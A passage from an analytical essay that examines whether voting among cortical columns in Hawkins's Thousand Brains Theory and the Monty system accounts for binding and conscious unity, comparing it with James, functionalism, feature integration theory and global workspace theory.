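But the connections could have other uses. They might carry information about when and where something happened, so that a sudden noise on the left sharpens vision on that side.

The anatomy of these connections also fits the theory poorly. The 2026 paper reports that some of them run from layer 6 of one region to layers 1 and 6 of the other, whereas the 2017 model connects columns through layers 2 and 3. In the theory, cells in layer 6 represent a column's location on the object. Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2019 that long-range connections between such cells "do not make sense", because every column has a different location. Monty's votes do include locations, so a later version of the theory might give these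 connections a role.

Some evidence comes from decoding, in which researchers use brain activity to work out what a person or animal is perceiving. Hawkins and colleagues cite Smith and Goodale (2015), who decoded the categories of visual objects from activity in the early touch cortex. They also cite Heilbron and colleagues (2020), who found that the early visual cortex represents a letter more strongly when it is part of a word.

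Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often explain such findings by feedback, in which a higher region recognises the object and then sends signals down to the early ones. Something similar must have happened in both studies. The touch cortex gets no input from an object that the person only sees, so the information must have come from elsewhere in the brain. A word can affect the response to one of its letters only if some part of the brain has taken in more than that letter. Neither result shows that a column in an early region can identify an object from its own input.

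Hawkins's theory itself includes this kind of feedback. When a higher column recognises a mug with a logo on it, its broad connections to layer 1 bias many lower columns towards the logo. An experimenter might decode the logo from the lower region whether its columns identified it themselves or received it from the higher column. Decoding alone therefore can't distinguish the theory from its rival.

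A 2025 study of the tree shrew, a small mammal related to primates, is more promising. Hawkins and colleagues cite it as evidence that the first two visual regions can represent complex objects. The title of the study, by Lanfranchi and colleagues, refers to a "compressed hierarchy", which suggests a more modest reading, that the tree shrew goes through the usual stages of visual processing in fewer steps. Complex objects could then be represented early without every column having a model of them.

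Hawkins and colleagues rely more on border-ownership cells, neurons in V1 and the next visual region, V2, whose response to an edge depends on which side of it the object is on. Within a neuron's small window on the scene, the right-hand edge of a pale square on a dark background can look exactly the same as the left-hand edge of a dark square on a pale background. A border-ownership cell responds more to one than to the other, so it must receive information from outside its window. Hawkins and colleagues say this difference appears too quickly for top-down signals alone to produce it.

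The timing counts against one version of the feedback explanation, in which a region near the top of the hierarchy first identifies the object. It does not exclude a shorter loop, in which a circuit one level up detects a closed outline and quickly signals back to the cells along it. A cell could also signal which side of an edge belongs to a mug without the brain having any model of mugs. Border ownership therefore supports the idea that early regions use information about objects, but it is weak evidence that each column stores complete models of them.

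The 2019 paper offers an explanation for why decades of recordings from V1 found neurons that respond to edges and none that respond to mugs. If a column represents an object by a pattern across many cells, each cell takes part in the patterns for many objects, so a cell observed alone will seem to respond to a feature. This is a fair point about the limits of recording cells one at a time. It means that those recordings do not refute the theory, though they do not support it either.

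Better experiments could test two predictions from Hawkins and colleagues. The first is that researchers will reliably decode whole objects from primary sensory cortex if they use meaningful objects small enough for one column to model. The second is that when an animal attends to one part of a larger object, neighbouring levels of the hierarchy will represent the part and the whole at the same time. To rule out feedback from higher regions, an experiment would have to find the object's pattern in V1 before that feedback could arrive, or while it was blocked.

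The reference frames that columns would need to build such models are just as uncertain. In 2025, Yu and colleagues found grid-like activity in the human parietal cortex that represented the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. Hawkins and colleagues say the theory would predict exactly this, but accept that nobody knows which layer produced the activity or how widespread such codes are. They write that there is "no conclusive evidence" for object-centred reference frames in all columns. The necessary cells are hard to record because the animal must be awake and exploring a familiar object while researchers monitor many neurons deep in the cortex.

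Even if only higher regions represent whole objects, those regions could still vote with one another, and vision and touch could still agree on "mug". The early regions would supply features but not vote, so voting would involve far fewer models, each of which had already combined input from a large area. Voting would then differ much less sharply from ordinary convergence.

### Whether columns are units

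Horton and Adams raised a more basic doubt in their 2005 review, concluding that the cortical column had failed as a unifying principle. One of their main examples was the ocular dominance column, a band of visual cortex whose cells favour one eye. Some species have these bands and others don't, and they vary even among members of the same species, yet no visual ability seems to depend on them. They also concluded that neuroscientists would have to describe the circuits of each cortical area one by one.

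Part of this criticism does not apply to columns as Hawkins defines them. Hawkins and colleagues use the word for a patch large enough to include every cell type and every kind of response found in that area, whereas an ocular dominance column is a group of cells that share one preference. Ocular dominance columns could be a by-product of development even if Hawkins's columns have a useful function. His theory also does not need columns to have physical borders.

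The recommendation to study each area separately is a more direct challenge, because the theory depends on one basic circuit doing the same job everywhere. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins responds to similar doubts by granting that evolution has adjusted the circuit from place to place, but he thinks the similarities matter more. For instance, primates have extra layers in V1 that dogs, cats and rats lack, but all of them can see, so the extra layers can't be essential to vision. He also points out that in blind people the visual cortex takes on other work, such as touch.

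Both observations fit a shared circuit, but they don't show what the circuit computes. A general-purpose circuit that learned to detect features would fit them equally well. Hawkins tells Rutt that Mountcastle's idea of a common algorithm is definitely true. Even if it is, separate evidence is needed that the algorithm builds models of whole objects.

Giving up physical borders also has a drawback. If a column is any suitably sized patch, the cortex has no definite number of voters. Voting could still work, since it requires only laterally connected groups of cells with different evidence. But overlapping patches share much of their input, so their agreement partly reflects the same observation counted more than once.

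## Why agreement may fall short of binding

Even if the theory is right and every column that senses the mug settles on "mug" by voting, it may not follow that anyone perceives one mug. William James raised a similar problem about minds in general in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

### Twelve men and a sentence

James argued against the theory that minds consist of smaller bits of mind. He asked the reader to imagine twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence". He argued that a hundred feelings packed together are still a hundred feelings. If a consciousness of the whole group did appear, it would be a new, hundred-and-first feeling.

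Columns have two advantages over James's men, since they communicate and each has a model of the whole object. The men would match them if each knew many poems by heart, heard one word of a line, and called out the poems it might come from. Once all twelve had settled on the same poem, each could recite the line. Each man would then have the whole sentence in mind, but there would still be twelve thinkers. On this analogy, columns that all represent "mug" give the brain many representations of a mug, and their agreement doesn't turn these into one experience.

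One reply is that columns are not like men. Each man has a mind to begin with, which is why it is puzzling how twelve minds could become one. If a single column has no experience, there are no small minds to combine, and the experience of the mug could belong to the whole network from the start. James himself thought that a state of consciousness goes with the activity of the whole brain and has no smaller conscious states as parts. But on that view agreement does not explain the unity, because the whole brain would have one state of consciousness whether or not its columns agreed. (James later changed his mind. In *A Pluralistic Universe*, published in 1909, he accepted that small consciousnesses could combine into larger ones, though he said he had to give up ordinary logic to believe it.)

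Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, reply differently. They hold that two states belong to one consciousness if they affect each other, and together affect reasoning and action, as the states of one mind do. Sydney Shoemaker, the critic of Bayne's book, defended a view of this kind. Unity is then sufficiently rich mutual influence, which James's men lack because they only stand next to one another.

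Columns influence one another through votes, but this influence is not obviously rich enough for binding. When a person sees a mug and feels a burn, the pain can change what they do with the mug, and they can compare the two experiences and remember them together. A vote in Monty only changes the receiving module's scores, without passing on what the sender sensed.

Direct influence may also be rare if, as in the passage that markNZed quotes, each column votes with only a small random subset of the others. If each of 150,000 columns reached 100 others (an invented figure), it would directly influence less than 0.1% of them. Its influence could reach at most about 10,000 more in two steps and nearly all of them in three. A consensus could therefore spread quickly even though very few pairs of columns affect each other directly.

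The functionalist faces a difficult choice about whether indirect influence is enough for unity. If it is, it is hard to say why two people in conversation do not share a consciousness. If only direct influence counts, column A could be unified with B, and B with C, while A is not unified with C. The brain would then have overlapping experiences instead of a single one, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. A functionalist could set a threshold for how strong the influence must be, but would need a reason for choosing that threshold.

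### Countries and courts

Groups of people also influence one another in rich ways. Eric Schwitzgebel draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). He imagines "supersquids", intelligent aliens whose brains are spread among detachable limbs that stay in contact by light signals. If such creatures talked and behaved like conscious beings, he argues, denying them consciousness because their brains are in separate pieces would be mere prejudice.

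The United States is also made of separate parts. It pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors its own condition, and its people exchange a lot of information. Schwitzgebel roughly estimates how much people affect one another through sight alone. About 300 million people each have around 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one in 300 of these cells counts as a connection to another person, the total is about 10<sup>14</sup>, similar to the number of connections between neurons in a human brain.

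Without claiming outright that the United States is conscious, Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who thinks consciousness is entirely physical, and who would grant it to the supersquids, should either accept that the country is conscious or find a principled difference. A functionalist who wants to avoid national consciousness therefore has to say what kind of influence matters, as well as how much. Agreement matters little whether one accepts national consciousness or looks for a difference. Americans disagree about most things, and the country would not become a better candidate for consciousness if they all voted the same way.

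Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a different kind of group unity in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a court or a company can be an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own, but that simple voting may not give it a coherent set of beliefs. In their example from legal theory, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

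| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three verdicts contradict one another. The court can avoid this, for example, by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from them. Monty's modules avoid a similar problem because they vote on complete hypotheses. If they voted on the object and its rotation separately, the most popular object and the most popular rotation might form a combination that few or no modules had favoured.

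A court with a good procedure can reach a single, coherent verdict and act on it. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List argues tentatively that group agents have no experience, because their members are not integrated as integrated information theory requires. If he is right, a system can have unified judgements without phenomenal unity, so consensus among columns would not by itself show that a brain has phenomenal unity.

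### White in one module, warm in another

Even someone who accepts the functionalist reply might doubt that voting binds the mug's features. Monty's votes leave out colour and temperature, so a system with both sight and touch would keep the mug's whiteness in its visual modules and its warmth in its touch modules, even after all the modules had agreed on "mug".

Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed the feature integration theory in 1980 to explain how people bind features. According to the theory, the visual system first registers simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, with a separate map for each kind of feature. Attention then selects one place at a time, and the features that the maps record there are combined into one object.

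Treisman and Gelade tested this by asking people to find a letter in a display. When the target was the only blue letter, adding more letters barely slowed them. When it was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, they had to combine colour with shape, and each extra letter added roughly 30 milliseconds. When there was no target, each extra letter added more than twice as much time. This is about what would happen if people checked the letters one by one and stopped when they found the target, on average halfway through. Later experiments found that people can search quickly for some combinations of features, so slow search is weaker evidence for the theory than it first seemed.

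The theory also predicts that people will combine features wrongly when they cannot attend to each object. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt (1982) briefly showed people a row of coloured letters with a digit at each end, and asked them to report the digits first. They sometimes reported a letter in the colour of one of its neighbours. These errors, called illusory conjunctions, were more common than reports of colours or letters that had not appeared, so guessing does not easily explain them.

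In 1995, Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman described a patient, R.M., who had damage to both parietal lobes and great difficulty locating what he saw. He made the same kind of error even when he could look at two letters for as long as ten seconds. This fits Treisman's view that people join features by their location.

Monty also joins features by location, and it does so inside a module before any vote. For each point in its model of the mug, the module stores a single record:

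(x<sub>i</sub>, R<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the point's location, R<sub>i</sub> is the orientation of the surface there, and n<sub>i</sub> contains other features, such as colour.

The white of the mug and the curve of its side are recorded together because they come from the same point. Leadholm and colleagues call this step "binding". The Thousand Brains Project likewise describes cortical columns as joining features to locations before they vote. Proponents can therefore say that voting was not meant to join colour to shape, since each column has already done so.

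That is a good answer for features that reach the same module. But Monty's task is easier than the brain's, because its simulated camera supplies colour and depth together for each point, whereas the brain processes colour and shape partly in different places. Even Monty's finger-like sensor detects colour. The published tests therefore do not include the harder case, in which one module receives only the white and another only the warmth.

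One of the tests shows how little information about colour the winning hypothesis contains. Leadholm and colleagues replaced every colour reading with the same intense blue, while also using unfamiliar rotations and noisy sensors. Monty still identified 73.1% of the objects, compared with 88.1% under the same conditions with normal colours. Colour helped, but Monty gives the same answer whether the mug it recognises is blue or white. If the brain's consensus is similar, it cannot account for the difference between seeing a white mug and seeing a blue one.

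A proponent might reply that the consensus works like an address. Suppose the visual module assigns white to a mug, and the touch module assigns warmth to the same mug in the same position. A further process could collect the features from every module whose leading hypothesis is that mug. The combined result would represent the mug as white and warm, without mixing up these features with those of a cold red can nearby.

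This reply partly solves the engineering problem of binding, but something has to collect the features, and Monty has no process for doing so. Learned associations could supply some of the features. A visual module that recognises a mug might activate a memory that the mug usually feels smooth and hard. But the same mug may be hot now and cold in an hour. Only the current signal from the skin carries information about its temperature, and the vote doesn't include that information.

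Developers could add temperature to the votes. If a vote for "mug" also included "warm", the visual module could store the warmth alongside the color white. But the system would then contain a single model of both how the mug looks and how it feels, which Hawkins and colleagues said in 2019 the cortex did not need. The modules would also be sharing what they sensed, which is different from agreeing on what the object is.

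### Two mugs on a table

People rarely see one object by itself. If a lamp stands next to the mug, votes from columns sensing the lamp should not affect what the other columns conclude about the mug. In the 2017 network they could, because votes carry only an object's identity. Suppose a column's input fits both the side of a mug and the stem of a lamp. If most of its neighbours are sensing the lamp, their votes will lead it to conclude "lamp" even if its sensor is on the mug. A column whose input fits only the mug would not be misled, because votes cannot override its own input.

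Monty's votes can separate objects better because they include a location. Take two identical mugs like the one in the earlier example, 10 cm tall and both upright, with their central axes 15 cm apart. The sending module's sensor is on the rim of the left mug, at (4, 10). The receiving module's sensor is on the handle of the right mug, which is at (7, 5) in that mug's own coordinates, or 22 cm to the right of the left mug's axis. The displacement between the sensors is therefore

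d = (22 − 4, 5 − 10) = (18, −5)

and the vote predicts that the receiving sensor is at

(4, 10) + (18, −5) = (22, 5).

The predicted location is empty air, 15 cm beyond the left mug's handle. The receiving module's best hypothesis puts its sensor at (7, 5), so the vote has little or no effect. If both sensors had been on the left mug, the prediction would have been (7, 5) and the vote would have counted. Geometry can therefore keep votes about two mugs separate even though both are for "mug".

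The method should work less well when modules have only just started to explore. They then have many hypotheses, and some will match by accident. A mug on a saucer could also fit a single object with a wide base. Two further cues might help the modules to work out which votes concern the same object:

- **Attention.** The system could count votes only from modules whose sensors are within a selected region, much as attention selects a place in Treisman's theory.
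- **Timing.** Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that neurons responding to the same object fire in step. Columns could then give more weight to votes from columns whose activity is in step with their own.

Leadholm and colleagues did not have to choose among these methods, because they showed Monty one isolated object at a time. Monty keeps its camera on that object by reversing any movement that causes a sudden change in depth, which indicates that the camera has moved off the edge. But neither this reversal nor the rule that stops Monty once two modules have converged sorts the votes of modules that are sensing different objects. In a scene with a mug and a lamp, one module could correctly converge on the mug and another on the lamp, and Monty would stop without the two having agreed.

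Sensing several objects at once could also disrupt learning. The Thousand Brains Project proposes that modules learn which of their identifiers occur together. If one module often senses a cup while another senses its saucer, they may come to treat "cup" and "saucer" as names for the same object. The learning rule that Hawkins and colleagues propose for the cortex carries the same risk. Associations from chance pairings would probably fade with experience, but cups and saucers appear together too often for that.

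Even if modules always sorted their votes correctly, they would reach one consensus about the mug and another about the lamp. A person sees both objects side by side in one scene, so something other than vote sorting must bring them together. In the Thousand Brains Theory, the best candidate is the hierarchy that relates parts to wholes.

### The logo and the cup

When a column in a lower region represents a logo and one in a higher region represents the cup that bears it, no single object wins the vote across the cortex. The connections between these columns carry different information in each direction. The lower column sends up the logo's identity, but not the letters or shapes in the column's model of it. The higher column treats "logo" as a feature at a location on the cup. It can signal back which part of the logo the lower column should be sensing, but only if it has already recognised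 the cup with the logo. The lower column has no equivalent information to send, since the same logo might be on a hat.

The two columns learn the arrangement one point at a time. At each point where the eye rests, they link

location on the cup ↔ (logo, location on the logo, orientation of the logo relative to the cup).

Learning each point separately allows for a logo that bends halfway along. A single position and angle for the whole logo would be simpler to store, but it would not work for a bent logo.

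The relative orientation is useful because it stays constant when the cup turns. If the cup is at 30 degrees to the eye and the logo at 120, the difference is 90 degrees. If the cup rotates by another 45 degrees, the angles become 75 and 165, and the difference is still 90. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the thalamus calculates this difference, although they have no detailed proposal for how. Their "best guess" is that it calculates relative size too. Nobody has yet tested this account of learning parts and wholes in a computational model, and Leadholm and colleagues left objects like the cup with its logo out of their experiments.

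If the account is right, it answers the complaint that there is no single winner. The columns for the cup and the logo can represent different objects and still be compatible at every point where they are linked, just as different words in a finished crossword share letters where they cross. The links also supply some of the scene unity that voting lacks, because they record that the logo is on the cup and where.

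But neither column represents the whole cup with its logo. The higher column represents the cup and where the logo is on it, but only the lower column represents the logo's letters. A person seems to see the letters and the cup together. If so, the content of that experience is spread across both columns and the links between them, and James could ask again what makes it one experience. A functionalist has a better answer here than in the case of voting, because each column constrains what the other represents, point by point, though little content passes between them.

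Timing is another difficulty. Hawkins and colleagues say that as few as two regions could learn many levels of structure by attending to one pair of levels after another. For example, the higher region might represent a dog while the lower one represents its head, and a moment later the higher one might represent the head while the lower one represents an eye. With only those two regions, the brain would never represent the dog and the eye at the same time, yet a person looking at a dog may have the impression of seeing both at once. Memory might fill the gap, or other regions might represent the remaining levels.

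The same mechanism could extend to a scene, with the mug and the lamp as parts of a desk. A column that modelled the desk would then represent what both objects are and where they are, but not the mug's white colour. It would not be a permanent centre either, because according to Hawkins and colleagues, no object is always higher in the hierarchy than another. A logo on a cup, for example, can itself include a picture of a cup.

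### A common map

Monty's modules share body-centred coordinates, which might seem to supply a single perspective. A perspective also has a centre, since a person sees the mug from a particular place, as near or far and to the left or right.

However, the centre makes no difference to how Monty recognises objects or votes. Suppose that developers replaced the body-centred system with one fixed to the kitchen wall. Every location x would become Qx + c, where Q is a rotation and c is a shift. The shift cancels out of the displacement between two sensors, which becomes Qd. Each hypothesis about the object's rotation changes from R to QR. When a module converts the displacement into the object's frame, it gets

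(QR)<sup>−1</sup>(Qd) = R<sup>−1</sup>Q<sup>−1</sup>Qd = R<sup>−1</sup>d,

which is the same as before. The same cancellation applies when a sensor moves and when a module compares an observation with its model. Monty would send the same votes and reach the same answer. What it needs is a common map, and it doesn't matter whether the map is centred on the body or the wall.

The centre matters a great deal for a person, as it would for a robot with a real arm, because it determines whether the mug is within reach. In the published tests, when Monty carries out a module's goal, the simulator moves the sensor straight to the chosen coordinates, so nothing is out of reach. A physical version would have to represent where the mug is relative to its body, and the map would then be closer to a point of view, at least for controlling action.

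In Hawkins's account, the thalamus corrects for rotation separately for each column, because two fingertips can touch the same mug at different angles, and cells in layer 6b of each column represent the rotation its own input needs. Each column therefore has the angle at which its own sensory patch meets the object, but the theory does not explain how these angles combine into the one viewpoint a person seems to have.

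Sharing a coordinate system would not combine the columns into a single point of view. Two robots that used the same coordinates could exchange votes about a mug with Monty's formula, each viewing it through its own camera. They would share a map of the kitchen but still see it from two separate points of view.

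## Global workspace theory and voting without a hub

Global workspace theory holds that a content is conscious if many of a system's specialised processes can use it at once, a definition that does not mention points of view. If voting made "mug" available in this way, the columns would have access unity, and the person would be conscious of the mug. Whether voting does this depends on what counts as a broadcast and on whether a broadcast needs a hub, a part of the network that carries an unusually large share of its communication.

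### From a theatre to ignition

Baars compared the mind to a theatre. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the audience consists of unconscious processes for vision, hearing, memory, language and movement, all working at the same time in the dark. These processes compete for access to a small lit stage at the front, and whatever wins becomes visible to the whole audience.

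Suppose a person is sitting in a kitchen with a mug on the table and a refrigerator humming. Visual processes identify the mug and auditory processes identify the hum, both without awareness. The workspace can hold very little, so the two results compete for it. Stimuli that are loud, bright, or relevant to what the person is doing have an advantage. If the person wants tea, the mug probably wins. Language processes can then name it, motor processes can reach for it, and memory can store its location. The hum stays unconscious until it enters the workspace.

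The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned the theatre metaphor into a proposal about neurons. In 1998, with Michel Kerszberg, they suggested that neurons with long axons, found mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, link the specialised regions. These workspace neurons excite each other and inhibit those that carry rival contents. A weak signal dies out among them, but a strong enough one grows until it dominates the network. Dehaene and Changeux call this sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity "ignition".

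A much simplified model shows why ignition is all or nothing. Let *a* be 1 when a group of workspace neurons is active and 0 when it is silent. At each step,

a(t+1) = 1 if I(t) + w·a(t) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise,

where *I* is the input from the senses, *w* is the strength with which the neurons excite one another, and θ is the threshold for activity. Take w = 0.8 and θ = 0.5. An input of 0.4 has no effect, while an input of 0.6 switches the group on. If the input then falls to zero, the group stays on, because 0.8 is still above the threshold. A small difference in the stimulus has produced a large difference in activity, which outlasts the stimulus.

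Bram van Vugt and colleagues (2018) looked for this pattern in monkeys. They trained the animals to move their eyes to one place when they saw a faint spot and to another when they did not. When a monkey missed the spot, its signal tended to fade on the way from V1 through a later visual region to the prefrontal cortex. When the monkey saw it, strong prefrontal activity followed. The same activity appeared when a monkey responded as if to a spot although there was none, so it matched what the monkey reported better than what was on the screen. But because the monkeys had to respond, some of the activity may reflect the decision to respond. (The Cogitate experiment, a large test on people, found only part of the ignition that the theory predicts.)

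### Does voting ignite?

Voting columns also support one another, so a spreading consensus might look like ignition. In the workspace model, however, enough support can replace input from the senses. In the 2017 network of simulated neurons, a cell stops firing when its own column's input disappears, no matter how many other columns still represent the mug.

Monty is closer to the workspace model, because a module adds the votes it receives to its scores and keeps the total. In the worked example with a mug, a bowl and a can, the mug's lead therefore survives when the sensors supply nothing new. But the lead grows steadily instead of accelerating, because each round of voting adds two points, the most that one sender at full weight can add. The convergence threshold is a sharp boundary, but crossing it only counts towards ending the trial and does not make the winning hypothesis spread further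 or faster.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes two measurements that would separate these properties. It uses artificial agents whose modules share a limited-capacity channel, and measures how abruptly activity in that channel jumps and how widely information spreads across the system. An eight-module Monty, in which every module votes with every other, would probably score high on spread and low on abruptness. Measuring spread alone would therefore make voting look more like a workspace than it is.

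### The four indicators

An artificial workspace might not need the kind of ignition the brain produces. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues looked for more general features. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) explains the approach, which is to derive from each leading theory the features it associates with consciousness and then check whether a given AI system has them. A system with more of these features is a better candidate for consciousness, but no number of them proves that it is conscious.

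Butlin, Long and colleagues returned to the method in 2025. Chandaria and colleagues point out that both versions depend on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Someone who rejects that view can still use the indicators to ask whether voting amounts to a workspace.

Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. The 2023 report predates the first published description of Monty, so the verdicts in this table are inferred from Monty's design and from what Hawkins and colleagues have written about the cortex.

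| Indicator | Monty in the published tests | The Thousand Brains Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules that work in parallel | Yes, though they barely differ | Yes |
| A workspace of limited capacity, with attention selecting what enters | No | Not through voting |
| Broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules | Partly | Partly |
| Attention that depends on the system's state, so that it can query modules in turn | Partly | Partly, and in more ways |

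Monty's modules run in parallel, and each can recognise an object alone. They are barely specialised, since in the voting tests they all apply the same algorithm to neighbouring camera patches. But the indicator is easy to meet, because the important question in workspace theory is how a system integrates its modules. The cortex clearly meets it, since the same basic circuit would model sights in one area and sounds or words in another.

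The second indicator causes the most trouble. A workspace must hold less than the modules that feed it can produce together, or they would have nothing to compete for. Monty has no such limit. If *L* modules each send *h* hypotheses to all the others, the number of hypotheses sent at each step is

h · L · (L − 1).

If each module sends 20 hypotheses to every other module, eight modules send 1,120 in total and sixteen send 4,800. A workspace that can hold four contents has the same capacity with eight modules or sixteen.

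Monty's modules filter information, but each does so independently. A sensor module can withhold an observation that has changed too little since the last one, and a learning module stops updating hypotheses that fall too far behind the leading one. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a vote as a set of all the objects and poses that the evidence still allows, and modules don't compete to send votes. Votes leave out colour and curvature, which limits their content, but a workspace also limits how many messages can circulate at once.

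The votes in transit in Monty do not together make up a workspace, however one defines the modules, because such a workspace would grow with the number of voters. Similar proposals exist for the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which every layer reads from and adds to a running representation called the residual stream. Simon and Long doubt that the residual stream is a workspace, and how it falls short depends on what counts as a module. If each layer is a module, for example, an early layer cannot read what a later one has written during the same pass.

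Monty comes closer to the third indicator. In Leadholm and colleagues' tests, every learning module sends its votes to every other, so a module's hypotheses about the mug are available throughout the group. But no single content goes to all of them. In an eight-module system, each module receives seven different sets of votes, and no two modules receive the same seven. Even if agreement spread through the whole cortex, it would concern only the object's identity and perhaps its pose.

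A module in Monty uses its two leading hypotheses to choose where to point the sensor next, so the system's state affects its input. The attention indicator also requires the ability to use the workspace to consult one module after another. To plan a dinner, for instance, a person might look in the fridge, recall what a guest dislikes and then imagine how a dish would taste. Clay and colleagues intend modules to exchange goals as well as votes, with a high-level module breaking a complex goal into simpler ones for modules below it. They also include connections that let higher modules bias lower ones. These mechanisms could support such controlled sequences, although the sequences would pass from module to module without a workspace.

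### Does a broadcast need a hub?

According to Chandaria and colleagues, workspace theory implies that a conscious AI system would need an appropriate "central and competitive informational hub". If that is right, voting does not meet the requirement, since one of its main attractions is that it avoids a centre.

A hub reduces wiring because *N* modules need only 2*N* one-way links to communicate through it. Hawkins's 150,000 columns would need 300,000 links with a hub, compared with about 22.5 billion for all-to-all voting.

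Murray Shanahan, who co-wrote *From cacophony to hierarchy*, had earlier developed a version of the theory based on the brain's wiring. In *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), he proposed that the workspace depends on a "connective core", a set of brain regions with many connections to one another and to the rest of the brain. The core works like a road network, carrying signals without monitoring or judging them. Because its capacity is limited, groups of processes compete to use it, and the winners can influence the brain as a whole.

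Anatomists have found something that fits this description. Network scientists speak of a "rich club" when the best-connected members of a network are also unusually well connected to one another. To test for one, they take the *N*<sub>k</sub> regions that have more than *k* connections, count the links *E*<sub>k</sub> among them, and calculate the proportion of possible links that exist:

r(k) = 2E<sub>k</sub> / (N<sub>k</sub>(N<sub>k</sub> − 1)).

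Well-connected regions would often be linked to each other by chance, so they count as a rich club only if they are more densely linked than in shuffled networks where each region keeps its number of connections. In 2011 Martijn van den Heuvel and Olaf Sporns reported that the human brain has a rich club. They identified twelve member regions, six in each hemisphere, including parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus.

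An all-to-all Monty has no rich club. Each of its eight modules is linked to the other seven, so *r* is 1 for the whole group, but it would still be 1 if the links were shuffled. Connections in the cortex are less evenly distributed, and some regions are hubs. This fits poorly with the idea that all columns vote on the same terms, but it does not refute voting, since columns in hub regions might have more influence than others. The hubs also do not show that the brain has a workspace, because a wiring diagram shows which routes exist but not whether a selected content travels along all of them at once.

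An old telephone exchange was a hub that didn't broadcast, since every call went through it but each call connected only two people. People with two-way radios tuned to the same channel can broadcast without a hub. Everyone hears whoever speaks, and no radio carries more traffic than the rest. The channel is still a bottleneck, because if two people speak at once, nobody can follow either.

Bernard Baars, Stan Franklin and Thomas Ramsøy defended a workspace much like this in *Global workspace dynamics* (2013). They argued that conscious contents are too varied for any one anatomical hub to produce them all, so the workspace must be a "functional hub", something the cortex and thalamus do together. Visual content might spread from the back of the brain, and a feeling of knowing from the front. They compared groups of neurons to radio stations competing for a narrow frequency band.

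Baars, who originated the theory, thinks, along with Franklin and Ramsøy, that a broadcast can start in many places. If they are right, the absence of a central region does not disqualify voting. But a functional hub still needs competition for limited capacity, and Monty failed the second indicator because it did not meet this requirement.

### A stage without a director

The Conscious Turing Machine illustrates the same point more exactly. The computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum designed it as a formal version of Baars's theatre and introduced it in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020). Despite its name, it is not a standard Turing machine. Baars's model includes a central executive. Blum and Blum deliberately left this out and formally defined the competition, as they explain in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024).

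The machine has a huge number of processors and one short-term memory, the stage. At every tick of a central clock, the stage holds a single small "chunk" of information. Blum and Blum define this chunk as the machine's conscious content, and in *Viewpoint* (2023) they define the machine's conscious awareness as the processors' reception of the broadcast chunk.

No processor decides which chunk gets on stage. The chunks meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and each has a weight *f* that reflects its importance. A chunk beats its opponent with a probability equal to its share of their combined weight, and the winner takes the combined weight into the next match. The probability that chunk *i* wins the whole tournament is then

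P(i) = f<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose the mug has a weight of 4, the hum 1, a stiff shoulder 2 and a worry about being late 3. If the mug meets the hum first, it wins with probability 4/5. It then has a weight of 5 and faces the winner of the other match, which also has a weight of 5, so its chance of winning the tournament is 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5. If it meets the shoulder first instead, its chance is 4/6 × 6/10, which is again 2/5. A processor therefore gains no advantage from its position in the tournament.

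In this respect the machine is as decentralised as voting, but a single broadcast stage still limits what gets through. Processors can also connect directly and exchange chunks without using the stage, which Blum and Blum classify as unconscious communication. By their definitions, lateral votes would be unconscious too, so columns that exchanged only votes could agree completely about the mug without the system becoming aware of it.

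### Voting as a distributed broadcast

A proponent of voting can reply that a content can reach every process through voting as well as from a stage. Baars, Franklin and Ramsøy offer some support for this. In their account, a conscious content arises when several streams of input settle on a winner, much as columns do, and this sets off an "any-to-many" broadcast lasting about 100 to 200 milliseconds. In voting, any column can contribute to the consensus and none controls it. Once the columns have settled, all of them already represent "mug", so broadcasting it again would seem to add nothing.

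This argument depends on whether the columns use what they receive. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, consider this use the theory's central claim and developed a test for it. They trained a small language model whose modules communicate only through a workspace. One module has information about who is holding each object, and another has information about where each person is. The second module can work out the answer to "Where is the football?" only if it receives the name of the person holding the football. It might combine that name with its own information, or just pass on an answer that the first module had somehow worked out.

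To find out, He and Wu replaced one message with a message from a different scene. In the original scene, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other scene, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The model would answer "room" if the receiving module did not use the new message, and "kitchen" if the module passed on the other scene's answer. It would answer "hospital" only if the module combined the new name with its own information. The model gave this combined answer in 97% of cases after the swap and in 0.4% without it.

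The same test works for votes. In this example, the scores are invented, the locations match, and votes have a weight of 1. The receiving module scores a mug slightly higher than a plate, and the replacement votes come from a module that scores the plate slightly higher.

| Object | Receiver before | Sender's score | Vote | Receiver after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 6 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Bowl | 5 | 5 | +0.6 | 5.6 |
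| Plate | 1 | 6 | +1 | 2 |

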